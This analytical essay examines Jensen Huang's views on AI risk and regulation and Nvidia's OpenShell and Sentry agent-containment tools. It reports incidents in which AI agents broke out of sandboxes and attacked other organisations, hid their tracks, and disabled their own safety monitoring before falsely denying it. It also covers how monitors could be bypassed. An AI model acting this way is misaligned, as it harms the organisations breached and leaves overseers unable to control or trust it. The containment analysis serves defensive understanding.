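When Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, Huang told him that "you saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. When Trump suggested that politics or China lay behind the opposition to AI, Huang answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. In these reports, Huang does not use the word "hoax" himself, but he agrees with Trump, who had just used it.

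The Anthropic whistleblower whose courage he praised that day was Jacob Coxon, and Huang added that organisations should take such people seriously.

Huang's advice to companies is known only from paraphrases, which differ. Stanciuc wrote that companies should "pace themselves", while Dina wrote "pause or pace", and a pause would be a much larger concession. Dina considers the advice close to the slowdown that Amodei proposed. But Amodei wants every frontier lab to slow down, including those that feel confident, whereas Huang addressed only companies that already feel out of control. His advice is also consistent with a zero chance of the world ending, since a company can lose control of its agents without destroying humanity. The advice therefore doesn't show that he changed his mind in four days.

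His tone did harden over a longer period. In December 2025 he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely". In January he admitted that the pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things" and that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side. In May he still thought that people who warned of an apocalypse were trying to be helpful. By September he was calling AI leaders irresponsible and questioning their motives. His opinion of the people giving the warnings clearly fell, but his estimate of the risk may not have changed, because "extremely unlikely" in general is consistent with "0%" by 2030.

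By then the warnings also threatened Nvidia more directly. Its shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day of the All-In call, as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Huang was "talking his own book" but also "genuinely a techno-optimist". The January podcast supports the second description, since Huang made much the same argument there months before the share price fell.

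### "They really ought to stop working on it"

In the *Fortune* interview of 14 October, Huang said he did not know why anybody would support a technology that was going to end human civilisation. People who believe AI will do this, he said, "really ought to stop working on it". The remark implies that worried developers are either exaggerating their fears or wrong to keep working on AI.

The argument is strong against anyone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy civilisation whoever builds it, but few people at the frontier labs say that. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent" leaves a good chance that things go well. Still, people would expect a drug company to withdraw a product that it thought had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, so the labs need a better reply than saying the disaster is uncertain.

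Coxon took the course that Huang recommends and resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huang praised him for resigning, which is consistent with that recommendation.

The labs usually reply that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build the same thing. Amodei made a version of this argument in September, writing that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argued that the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies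 govern it.

This reply needs evidence about how a careful company affects everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the company leaves the field and 12 per cent if it stays. The company then does good by staying, even though 12 per cent is appalling. But if its presence makes its rivals move faster and raises the chance to 18 per cent, it should leave, however careful it is with its own models.

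Amodei describes a mechanism he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he runs the company and is not a neutral judge of it.

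Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the assumption that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei deplores, while it prepares to go public and advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. These arguments weaken the reply when the "others" are American rivals, who are chasing Anthropic and answer to the same government. They weaken it less when the "others" are authoritarian states, which American regulation cannot reach.

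Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because a careful developer's lead helps only if care is enough. If nobody knows how to control a much more capable system, careful and careless companies reach the same disaster, perhaps a few months apart.

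Amodei makes an unusual promise. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". He therefore accepts Huang's principle and disputes only whether its condition has been met. His promise also limits the labs' reply, because Anthropic would stop even though rivals and authoritarian states would still be there. Amodei does not say in that passage what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders have little way to hold the company to the promise.

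If every worried employee followed Huang's advice, the frontier labs would keep only the people who see little danger. Huang presumably wouldn't mind, because he thinks those people are right. But anyone unsure who is right has reason to worry about losing the staff most likely to notice something going wrong.

He also leaves out an option between carrying on and resigning. A developer can keep working while supporting rules that slow every company down together, so that no careless rival gains from one company's caution. Leo's call for law and oversight is consistent with this approach, and Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that includes speed limits.

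### Zero incidents and Sam Altman

In the same October interview, Huang said, "I'm willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity." Nolan contrasted this with remarks by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had told *Vanity Fair* earlier that month that the world may have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, misuse and scams, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI.

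Altman adds up benefits and harms across the whole world without considering whether the same people receive both. Someone who loses their savings to a scam gains little from another person's medical breakthrough. The argument is also convenient for him as the head of the company whose agents hacked Hugging Face. But he is being candid, since criminals misuse every widely available technology, and if a billion people use AI, some of them will use it to steal.

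The two men are partly talking about different things. Huang's remedy, containment, deals with agents that go beyond what their owners allow. It doesn't stop an owner who wants the agent to break into a bank, because that owner will give it the access it needs. Altman counted such misuse among the harms to accept, and in a later interview with Politico he warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models. Huang was promoting open-source models in Europe that week. His standard of zero is hardest to meet for these models, because anyone can run them without containment or monitoring.

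Huang went on to say that "we should do everything we can to avoid them", which suggests that he meant zero incidents as a goal, in the way that an airline aims for no crashes but keeps flying. Agents at several companies had already caused incidents by October, so a strict rule would require those companies to stop until they could guarantee no more. Huang wanted them to continue and contain their agents better.

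Altman, who accepts some harm, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but Huang opposed it despite saying he accepts none. Huang's position makes sense only if engineers can, as he claims, prevent the incidents without slowing down. Every further escape by an AI agent will be evidence against this claim, at least where the developer was using the containment he recommends.

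## Does Huang oppose all limits and regulation?

Leo said on the plane that Huang wants "no limits placed and no government regulation". Limits on AI can take at least four forms, and Huang treats them differently. A company can limit itself, for instance by refusing to release a product it considers unsafe. Several companies can agree on voluntary standards, such as a shared test. A government can pass laws on how people use AI, such as a ban on screening tenants with a biased algorithm. It can also pass laws on how companies develop AI, such as a requirement that an outside laboratory test every frontier model before release.

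A law on how AI is used mostly does not restrict the developer. In the example of the biased algorithm, the landlord breaks the law, but the company that trained the underlying model may not have broken it. That company would be bound by a law on development before any customer had used the model.

The phrase "no limits" seems to be Leo's own. Huang said something similar at the Dreamforce conference on 15 September, according to *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But he was talking about Nvidia's ambitions, not AI safety, and added that the sky was the limit for every industry and country.

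### Limits that companies set themselves

Huang clearly supports companies holding back products when they doubt their safety. At Dreamforce he told companies not to release a product if they were unsure of its functions, capabilities or safety. He said a company should pause and make sure it had done everything right if it felt that it was out of control or that its product would not be safe. Сизов quotes this advice as direct speech in Ukrainian, so the exact English may differ, but the quotation does include the recommendation to pause.

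Huang relies on the market to make companies follow this advice. He said market forces already discourage companies from releasing dangerous products, and Ingham (2026) reports the same argument in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. This argument works well when the buyer suffers the harm. For example, a law firm whose AI system invents court cases will look for another supplier, so suppliers have a reason to prevent such errors.

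The market gives weaker protection to people who never bought the product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, satisfied ChatGPT users had little reason to cancel their subscriptions over it. Customers also cannot punish a failure that a company does not disclose. Сизов adds that even well-intentioned companies ship faulty products.

These objections count against relying on self-restraint alone. They don't make Huang an opponent of it, and on this point "no limits" misdescribes him.

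### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

The day after the pope's press conference, Huang signed a set of voluntary standards. Trump had invited technology executives to lunch at the White House on Tuesday 29 September. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among the guests. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Speaker Johnson also came. Huang sat at Trump's right, according to a seating chart Trump posted.

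Trump signed the accord with Huang, Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman and Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls worked. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems, which is roughly what went wrong in July.

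After the meeting Amodei said that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. The AP's report doesn't quote Huang, so his signature is the main evidence of where he stood that day, though it doesn't show how he argued over lunch. The accord may not have been his idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before.

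The accord requires little of the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. He spoke of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, was more favorable and thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs.

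An external auditor is a step towards the "independent oversight" that Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays it, and on what happens after a bad report. In financial audits, a company pays the firm that audits its books, but the law sets standards for the audit and punishes fraud. Under the accord, the company's own board receives the findings.

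The signatories wrote that it "may make sense", in time, to turn the companies' steps into law. That goes further than anything Huang had said in September. Two weeks before the document, he had said at Dreamforce that no new laws were needed. The word "may" does not commit the signatories to legislation, and a signatory could have accepted the sentence just to get the document finished. Even so, someone who opposed all regulation on principle would have had a reason to object to it.

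Leo could not have known about the accord when he spoke, but Huang knew about it when *Fortune* interviewed him on 14 October. It would have been his best answer to the charge that he wanted no limits. He may have been alluding to it when he mentioned "auditing, governance and standards", but he does not name it in the published quotations.

### Laws on how people use AI

On 2 September, Huang gave his fullest account of what governments should regulate at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, interviewed him on stage. The United States, which hosted the meeting, had given the other members a similar message the day before, pressing them to avoid creating new AI rules, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

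Hong quotes Huang as saying that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Gizmodo also quotes the second phrase, along with his statement that companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely". A longer Chinese account, 金融界's *黄仁勋G20发言* (2026), translates both phrases. The three accounts agree closely enough to leave little doubt about what he said.

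According to the Chinese report, Huang justified his view by telling the ministers that the worst outcome for a country would be to miss the technology and fall behind, and that a country full of fear and uncertainty could not develop. He asked for balance, but he weighed the harm from too much regulation only against the harms AI has already caused, leaving out the larger ones that worry Amodei and the pope.

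Actual harm is a broad category that includes fraud with cloned voices, chatbots that endanger children and software that unfairly refuses people loans. A government that followed Huang's stated position could therefore regulate a great deal. The News International's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang urges G20 nations to avoid AI rules* (2026) reports that he wanted rules tailored to the uses of the technology, which is consistent with laws against such harms.

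Two weeks later, at a meeting on AI held by King Charles, he put it more briefly: "Regulate the products." *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said lawmakers should not regulate AI as they do social media. The slogan is clear enough for a car or a medical device that contains an AI model, because an agency already checks those products. It is less clear for the model itself, which OpenAI and Anthropic also sell as a product. If "products" includes frontier models, a government following the slogan could test them before release, as it does medicines. Huang's other remarks suggest that he meant finished applications.

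That advice seems to conflict with his claim at Dreamforce, in the same week, that no new laws were needed. But he probably thinks existing product laws are good enough and only need to be enforced, which would make the two consistent. At Dreamforce he described AI as hardware and software made by people, which people and current laws could therefore govern. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, also reports that he urged the use of existing laws over new AI regulation.

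In the United States, relying on existing laws means relying mostly on general ones, such as those on fraud, discrimination and defective goods. Fortune (2025) reported that members of Congress proposed many bills in 2025 on AI's effects in dozens of industries, and that none had become law by early December. General laws can cover a surprising amount of bad conduct, but a tenant who suspects a biased algorithm must first find out whether her landlord used one, and discrimination law may not require the landlord to tell her.

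The states have done more, and here Huang's conduct does not fit well with his principle. On 3 December 2025 he told members of Congress that state-by-state regulation would slow the progress of AI, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him of pushing for pre-emption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. Her office said in a statement on the committee's website that the state laws in question protect children, renters and working families from exploitation by AI.

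Warren opposes Huang and chose the most sympathetic examples. But if her description is right, many of these laws address actual harm, which Huang told the G20 that governments should regulate, and some are existing laws of the kind he prefers. He has a reasonable reply, which is that a company cannot easily build one product to fifty sets of rules. That supports a single federal law that protects renters and children equally well, but not removing the state laws before that law is in place.

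The pope's charge is therefore too strong when applied to laws on how AI is used. Huang accepts that governments may regulate harmful uses and that companies must obey existing laws, but he has shown much less interest in new ones.

### Laws on how companies develop AI

Huang's opposition is firmest on regulation, and it began well before his quarrel with the pope. At Nvidia's first conference in Washington, in October 2025, he said America had to adopt AI more aggressively than any other country. Gizmodo reported that he added, "We can’t regulate our way out of this," and said the same of fear-mongering. In July 2026 he told Axios that policymakers should not let "science fiction" drive AI policy.

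At Dreamforce, Huang stated the principle behind these remarks, that safety is a problem for engineers and not for lawyers. But engineers and lawmakers usually work on the same problem. Engineers work out how to make a bridge stand up, and the law requires the builder to follow their calculations even when a cheaper design is available. Huang may be right that lawmakers can't specify how to contain an agent, but they could still require developers to contain it and let inspectors check.

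Huang compared AI to aviation when he spoke to the ministers in Chapel Hill. According to 金融界, he said that airlines take care of safety, while passengers care about where the technology can take them. That describes passengers accurately, but they can leave safety to others partly because the state regulates it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before any airline may carry passengers in it. If governments treated frontier models like airliners, developers would face far more regulation than Huang has ever proposed.

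His test would also allow more regulation than he seems to intend. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did actual harm, and they escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them. A law requiring developers to contain agents during evaluation would therefore address a danger that is no longer hypothetical, but it would still regulate development. Huang wants developers to contain their agents, and his company sells them the means to do so, but he leaves the decision to them.

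Some other executives at the G20 meeting did not share Huang's view. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reported that he and Altman urged ministers to embrace AI but differed on how governments should approach its risks. By the end of September, Trump's policy was close to Huang's. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) described Trump as urging unfettered development on the advice of Huang and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Their influence is hard to measure, and Trump had his own reasons to favour a boom that was lifting the stock market.

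So "no government regulation" is close to accurate for laws on AI development. The only real evidence against it is the accord's sentence about codifying the companies' steps, since a law requiring audits of frontier labs would regulate how they develop AI.

### Nvidia and the chip export controls

Huang's most sustained dealings with Congress have been about chips. For several years the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are partly meant to limit which AI systems China can develop, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of such chips. They also cost Nvidia more than any other form of regulation.

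In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. "I can’t imagine any policymaker thinking that that’s a good idea," he said, as quoted by Ma (2025) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. He argued that policies that harm China often harm America too, and sometimes harm it more. Earlier that year, the administration had been willing to let Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices sell some chips in China if the government took 15 per cent of the sales.

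Huang met Trump and the Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in Washington on 3 December 2025. According to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*, he supported export controls in general but opposed making Nvidia sell weaker chips to Chinese buyers, arguing that they would turn to other suppliers and China would progress anyway. The National (2025) reported that he also pressed the senators to drop a provision that would have made sales to China even harder.

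This was probably the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. Warren accused Huang of lobbying to block it. Eight days after Huang's meetings, Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported that Trump planned to let Nvidia export the H200, its second most advanced chip, in return for a 25 per cent levy. The timing suggests that Huang's visit helped, but Trump was already considering the sales.

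Until late 2026, much of this went on in private. Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify in public in June 2026 and instead offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reported. Warren later complained that he had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators and a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

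Nvidia's record on chips supports the pope's suspicion better than it supports his exact words. Huang says he favours export controls, so he does not oppose all government regulation. But when a particular rule threatened Nvidia's sales, he worked to weaken it. Many companies lobby this way, and he may sincerely believe the rule was bad for America. Still, the episode is a reason to look at what he does about specific bills in Congress as well as the principles he accepts on stage.

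### Huang's position in December 2026

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and its board reinstated him eleven days later. His resignation followed reports of extramarital affairs, one with a woman whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he disclosed that Trump phoned him twice between his resignation and reinstatement.

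Huang spoke for Nvidia again on 3 December, when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to discuss chip exports. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether the country could trust companies like Nvidia with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren saying, a month after the midterm elections, that the public had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" and that she would fight in the new Congress to rein in unlimited AI development.

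Under questioning, Huang conceded to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

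Huang's written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more deferential to government than anything he said in September. "The U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully," he wrote. He listed the limits that Nvidia had put on itself, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security and export controls, and a technology called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. He also wrote that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required.

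Huang's promise to obey the law is weak evidence that he supports regulation, because he could keep it while lobbying to change the law. His admission about smuggling is more revealing. "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote, and he called for industry and government to work in partnership. At Dreamforce he had said that market forces and the judgement of companies were enough to keep dangerous products off the market. But market forces encouraged chip smuggling, because Chinese buyers were willing to pay for banned chips, and Nvidia's own precautions did not stop them.

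He did not extend the lesson to AI models. In the statement, he proposed no law on how companies develop AI, and the only policy on models he defended was openness, arguing that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. The hearing was about exports, so his silence on other laws is weak evidence of his views on them. But he also did not use the statement to withdraw what he had said at Dreamforce about new laws.

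Leo's sentence is wrong about limits and half right about regulation. Huang asks companies to restrain themselves, has signed voluntary standards, and accepts export controls and existing laws on the use of AI. He resists new legislation, especially on how companies develop their models. *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for both law and independent oversight, so the pope correctly identified where the two disagree.

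## Could Nvidia's safety software have stopped the incidents?

Huang answered the pope mainly by citing Nvidia's work on technical guardrails. The value of that answer depends on whether the guardrails would stop the failures that have alarmed people, and on how much danger they can't prevent.

### Nvidia's safety work and its users

The open-source safety technology is the easiest to identify of the projects Kahn lists. It must at least include OpenShell, a program for running AI agents in closed environments. Nvidia publishes the code, so anyone can inspect, use or change it. OpenShell is the software half of the Open Agent Safety Platform, the product that prompted the pope's doubtful remark.

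The work on auditing, governance and standards is harder to identify, because Huang named no project in the published remarks. By governance he may have meant the same platform, which Nvidia's engineers describe as a way to govern agents and which keeps records an auditor could use. By standards he may have meant an industry alliance for open, secure AI that Nvidia and several other businesses formed in July. *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* (Saran, 2026) reported that the alliance aims to improve cyber defences. If these guesses are right, "governance" here means that a company sets rules for its own agents, rather than following rules set by outsiders.

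Nvidia said more than 100 organisations were using the platform at its launch, including Microsoft, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). According to Nvidia, the German software company SAP has built OpenShell into its AI platform for businesses, and SAP engineers help to design OpenShell. Red Hat is doing something similar with its own platform. In a press release of 1 December, Nvidia named more OpenShell adopters, including CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow.

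Most of Nvidia's partners use agents in their business or sell tools to firms that do, but the breaches that started the public argument happened at frontier labs. Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, joined as partners. OpenAI, Meta and Google were not on the list at launch, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). Even a partner may use the software in its products without using it to contain the models it is still testing.

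### How OpenShell and Sentry work

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which often runs on a different machine. The program sends the model a description of the task, carries out whatever action the reply calls for and sends back the result. This cycle can repeat for hours. OpenShell restricts the actions, while Sentry, the other half of the platform, monitors the agent from separate hardware.

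OpenShell runs the agent inside a closed environment called a sandbox. The agent starts with no access, and the operator grants only what the task needs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. Nvidia's *OpenShell* explains that they still apply when the agent writes and runs new code. Each sandbox has a supervisor, a program outside the agent's reach that checks outgoing requests against the operator's rules. A gateway manages many sandboxes at once. A policy prover uses formal logic to check that a set of rules never grants more access than the organisation allows.

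Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic separately from the machine's main processor. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a reference design in which this chip sits on the agent's only path to its model. Sentry can halt the agent by closing that path, because the agent cannot work out its next step without the model. Sentry also examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of trouble and keeps records that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Nvidia put Sentry on separate hardware so that it would keep working even if an agent took over the main machine.

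Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent how much she spent on flour in September. Her accountant has written a rule that lets the agent read invoices in the bakery's accounting service but not change or pay them. The policy prover has confirmed that this rule stays under the ceiling for all the bakery's agents. The agent's program sends the owner's question to the model. Sentry inspects the message on the way and lets it through, and the model replies that the program should fetch the September invoices.

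The program then sends a request to the accounting service. The supervisor holds the request at the edge of the sandbox, checks that the rule allows it, and only then adds the bakery's real password, which the agent never sees. The invoices come back, the program passes them to the model through Sentry, and the model adds up the flour.

Suppose the agent notices that a supplier's name is misspelt and tries to correct it. That would be helpful, but it means writing to the accounts, so the supervisor refuses. If the agent responded with one strange request after another, Sentry could cut it off, which Nvidia says takes milliseconds.

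The supervisor applies fixed rules, so it gives the same answer to the same request every time. Sentry also applies rules, but it uses AI models as well to classify what agents send and detect when their behaviour drifts. Such a classifier will sometimes miss a real problem or stop a harmless agent. There is little alternative to using AI, because people could not read all the traffic. Nvidia (2026) reports in a companion post on OpenShell that a single rack of its newest processors can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, describes the use of AI to monitor AI as a new era.

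### The comparison with web browsers

Huang compared containment to the way browsers isolate each website when he spoke to Nolan and Kahn. His engineers had made the comparison at greater length on launch day. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (Nvidia, 2026) argues that the web became safe by having browsers stop trusting the code in web pages, not by "requiring that web developers promise to be good".

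This is the best argument in the announcement. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model pursues only what its developer wants, but a sandbox that works will contain an agent even if it goes rogue.

But an agent is harder to confine than a web page. A page needs almost nothing from the computer that displays it, so the browser can restrict its access without making it much less useful. People want agents because they can read their mail, change their files and spend their money, and each of those permissions weakens the confinement. A page also runs the code its author wrote, while agents, according to Nvidia's engineers, adapt their behaviour to the systems around them to finish a task. An agent that meets an obstacle may therefore look for another route.

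The post also simplifies the history. It says that Amazon, Google, Netflix and Meta "were all built on this trust layer", meaning both encrypted connections and sandboxes. Encryption arrived in the mid-1990s, in time for the first online shops. But Chrome, which made it normal to run tabs in separate sandboxes, came out in 2008, when all four companies were already well established. Sandboxing made the web safer, but it can't have been what allowed those companies to start.

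Browser users were also protected by law. The United States had made breaking into computers a federal crime in the 1980s, and Britain followed in 1990. A person who wrote a malicious page therefore risked prison, in addition to having the page confined by the browser's sandbox. The comparison with browsers supports building containment, but it doesn't show that containment makes law unnecessary.

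### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The OpenAI agents that broke into it in July were trying to complete a test. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation on 26 August and found, according to ABC News, that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI published its own report the same day and called the breach a "warning shot for us and for the world".

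Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, told reporters at the launch, "From what we know, this new security platform could have stopped the breach," provided that frontier labs had been using it early on to evaluate their models. He claimed only that the platform "could" have stopped the breach, based on what outsiders knew about it and assuming that OpenAI had installed the product in advance.

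In that form the claim is plausible, because the platform is designed to address the main features of this incident. The agents needed to reach the internet, and OpenShell blocks access that the operator has not granted. They also coordinated on a large scale, and a monitor should notice that kind of traffic. They tried to hide what they had done, which is harder when the records are kept on a separate chip.

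However, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, so Boitano is in effect claiming that Nvidia's sandbox is better than the one OpenAI was using. It may well be, but it is also software, and software has flaws that its makers have not found. The policy prover can show that the rules never permit a certain action, but not that the program enforcing them has no bugs. Nvidia's answer to such bugs is Sentry, a second barrier on different hardware that an agent would still have to get past after breaking out of OpenShell.

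A convincing test would place equally capable agents inside the platform, give them a task like the one in July, and have an outside laboratory report the results. Boitano mentioned no such test in the remarks that reporters quoted. METR and Redwood's investigation could not show whether the software would have stopped the incidents either, because it came out a month before the product did.

Outside experts liked the product but claimed less for it than Boitano did. In a longer version of the AP's report, Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026) quote Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who called the platform a "step in the right direction". He had argued for some time that traditional cybersecurity could help control agents. But he said the platform leaves several problems unsolved, such as "what is a good security policy to configure the system with?"

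Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint was more enthusiastic. "I think we need more of what Nvidia is doing," he said in *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security* (Alspach, 2026), though he thought many businesses might not benefit right away. Both men endorsed the approach, but neither said in his published remarks that it would have protected Hugging Face.

Fernandes's question applies to the July breach. To test whether a model can hack, a lab has to let it attack a practice target, so the rules must allow attacks on that target and nothing else. Someone has to write those rules correctly before the test begins, because the supervisor will allow any action the rules permit by mistake.

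### OpenAI's other incidents

Huang's claim, made on 14 October, was broader than Boitano's because it covered every incident so far, not just the one in July. In late September, Axios's sources had said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Bomey lists some types, including escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. Many of these episodes may have been trivial, but until the investigators finished, nobody could know that containment would have prevented them all. Huang therefore probably meant only the incidents that companies had made public.

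By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations.

The best-known case after Hugging Face was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Containment might well have helped, because a sandbox that blocks every site the agent does not need would normally block a foreign government's health portal.

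But part of the complaint was about OpenAI's conduct. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Tamper-evident records could have helped OpenAI discover sooner what its agent had done, but they could not have ensured that the company told the government.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, too late for Huang to consider in his interview. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

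These two cases are the strongest evidence for Nvidia's design. An agent should not be able to switch off its own monitor, and the surest way to prevent that is to run the monitor on hardware the agent cannot reach. The design also makes the false denial matter less, because Sentry does not rely on the agent to report what it did.

Yet they also show where the design could fail. Companies increasingly use agents to maintain their computer systems, including the monitoring systems. If an engineer gives such an agent administrative control over everything, including the security chip, the separate hardware no longer protects anyone. In its launch post, Nvidia blamed the earlier breakouts on "tools, time, and ambiguous instructions". People will keep giving agents ambiguous instructions, though better containment limits the damage those instructions can do.

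So Huang's claim about "every incident" is stronger than the evidence. Containment does address the central failure in the breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare and in the two monitoring cases, but only a test could show whether Nvidia's version would have worked in each case.

### What containment leaves uncovered

Containment does not stop criminals, who give their agents whatever access an attack needs. On 24 November, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

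With resold access, the company that hosts the model could still detect the abuse and close the account, but when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, there is no hosting company to do this.

The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. This supports Huang's general view that engineering can deal with the problem. But the engineering in question is mostly the old work of protecting the victim's systems, and a hospital with outdated software does not become safer when a bank keeps its own agents in sandboxes.

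Open-weight models also raise a problem when their users mean no harm, because users don't have to run them in a sandbox and Nvidia cannot make them. OpenShell is free to download, and Nvidia says developers can extend it to processors from Arm and Intel, so careful users have little reason not to use it. Sentry, however, runs on Nvidia's own BlueField-4 hardware, so a student or a small firm with a cheaper machine would get OpenShell without Sentry.

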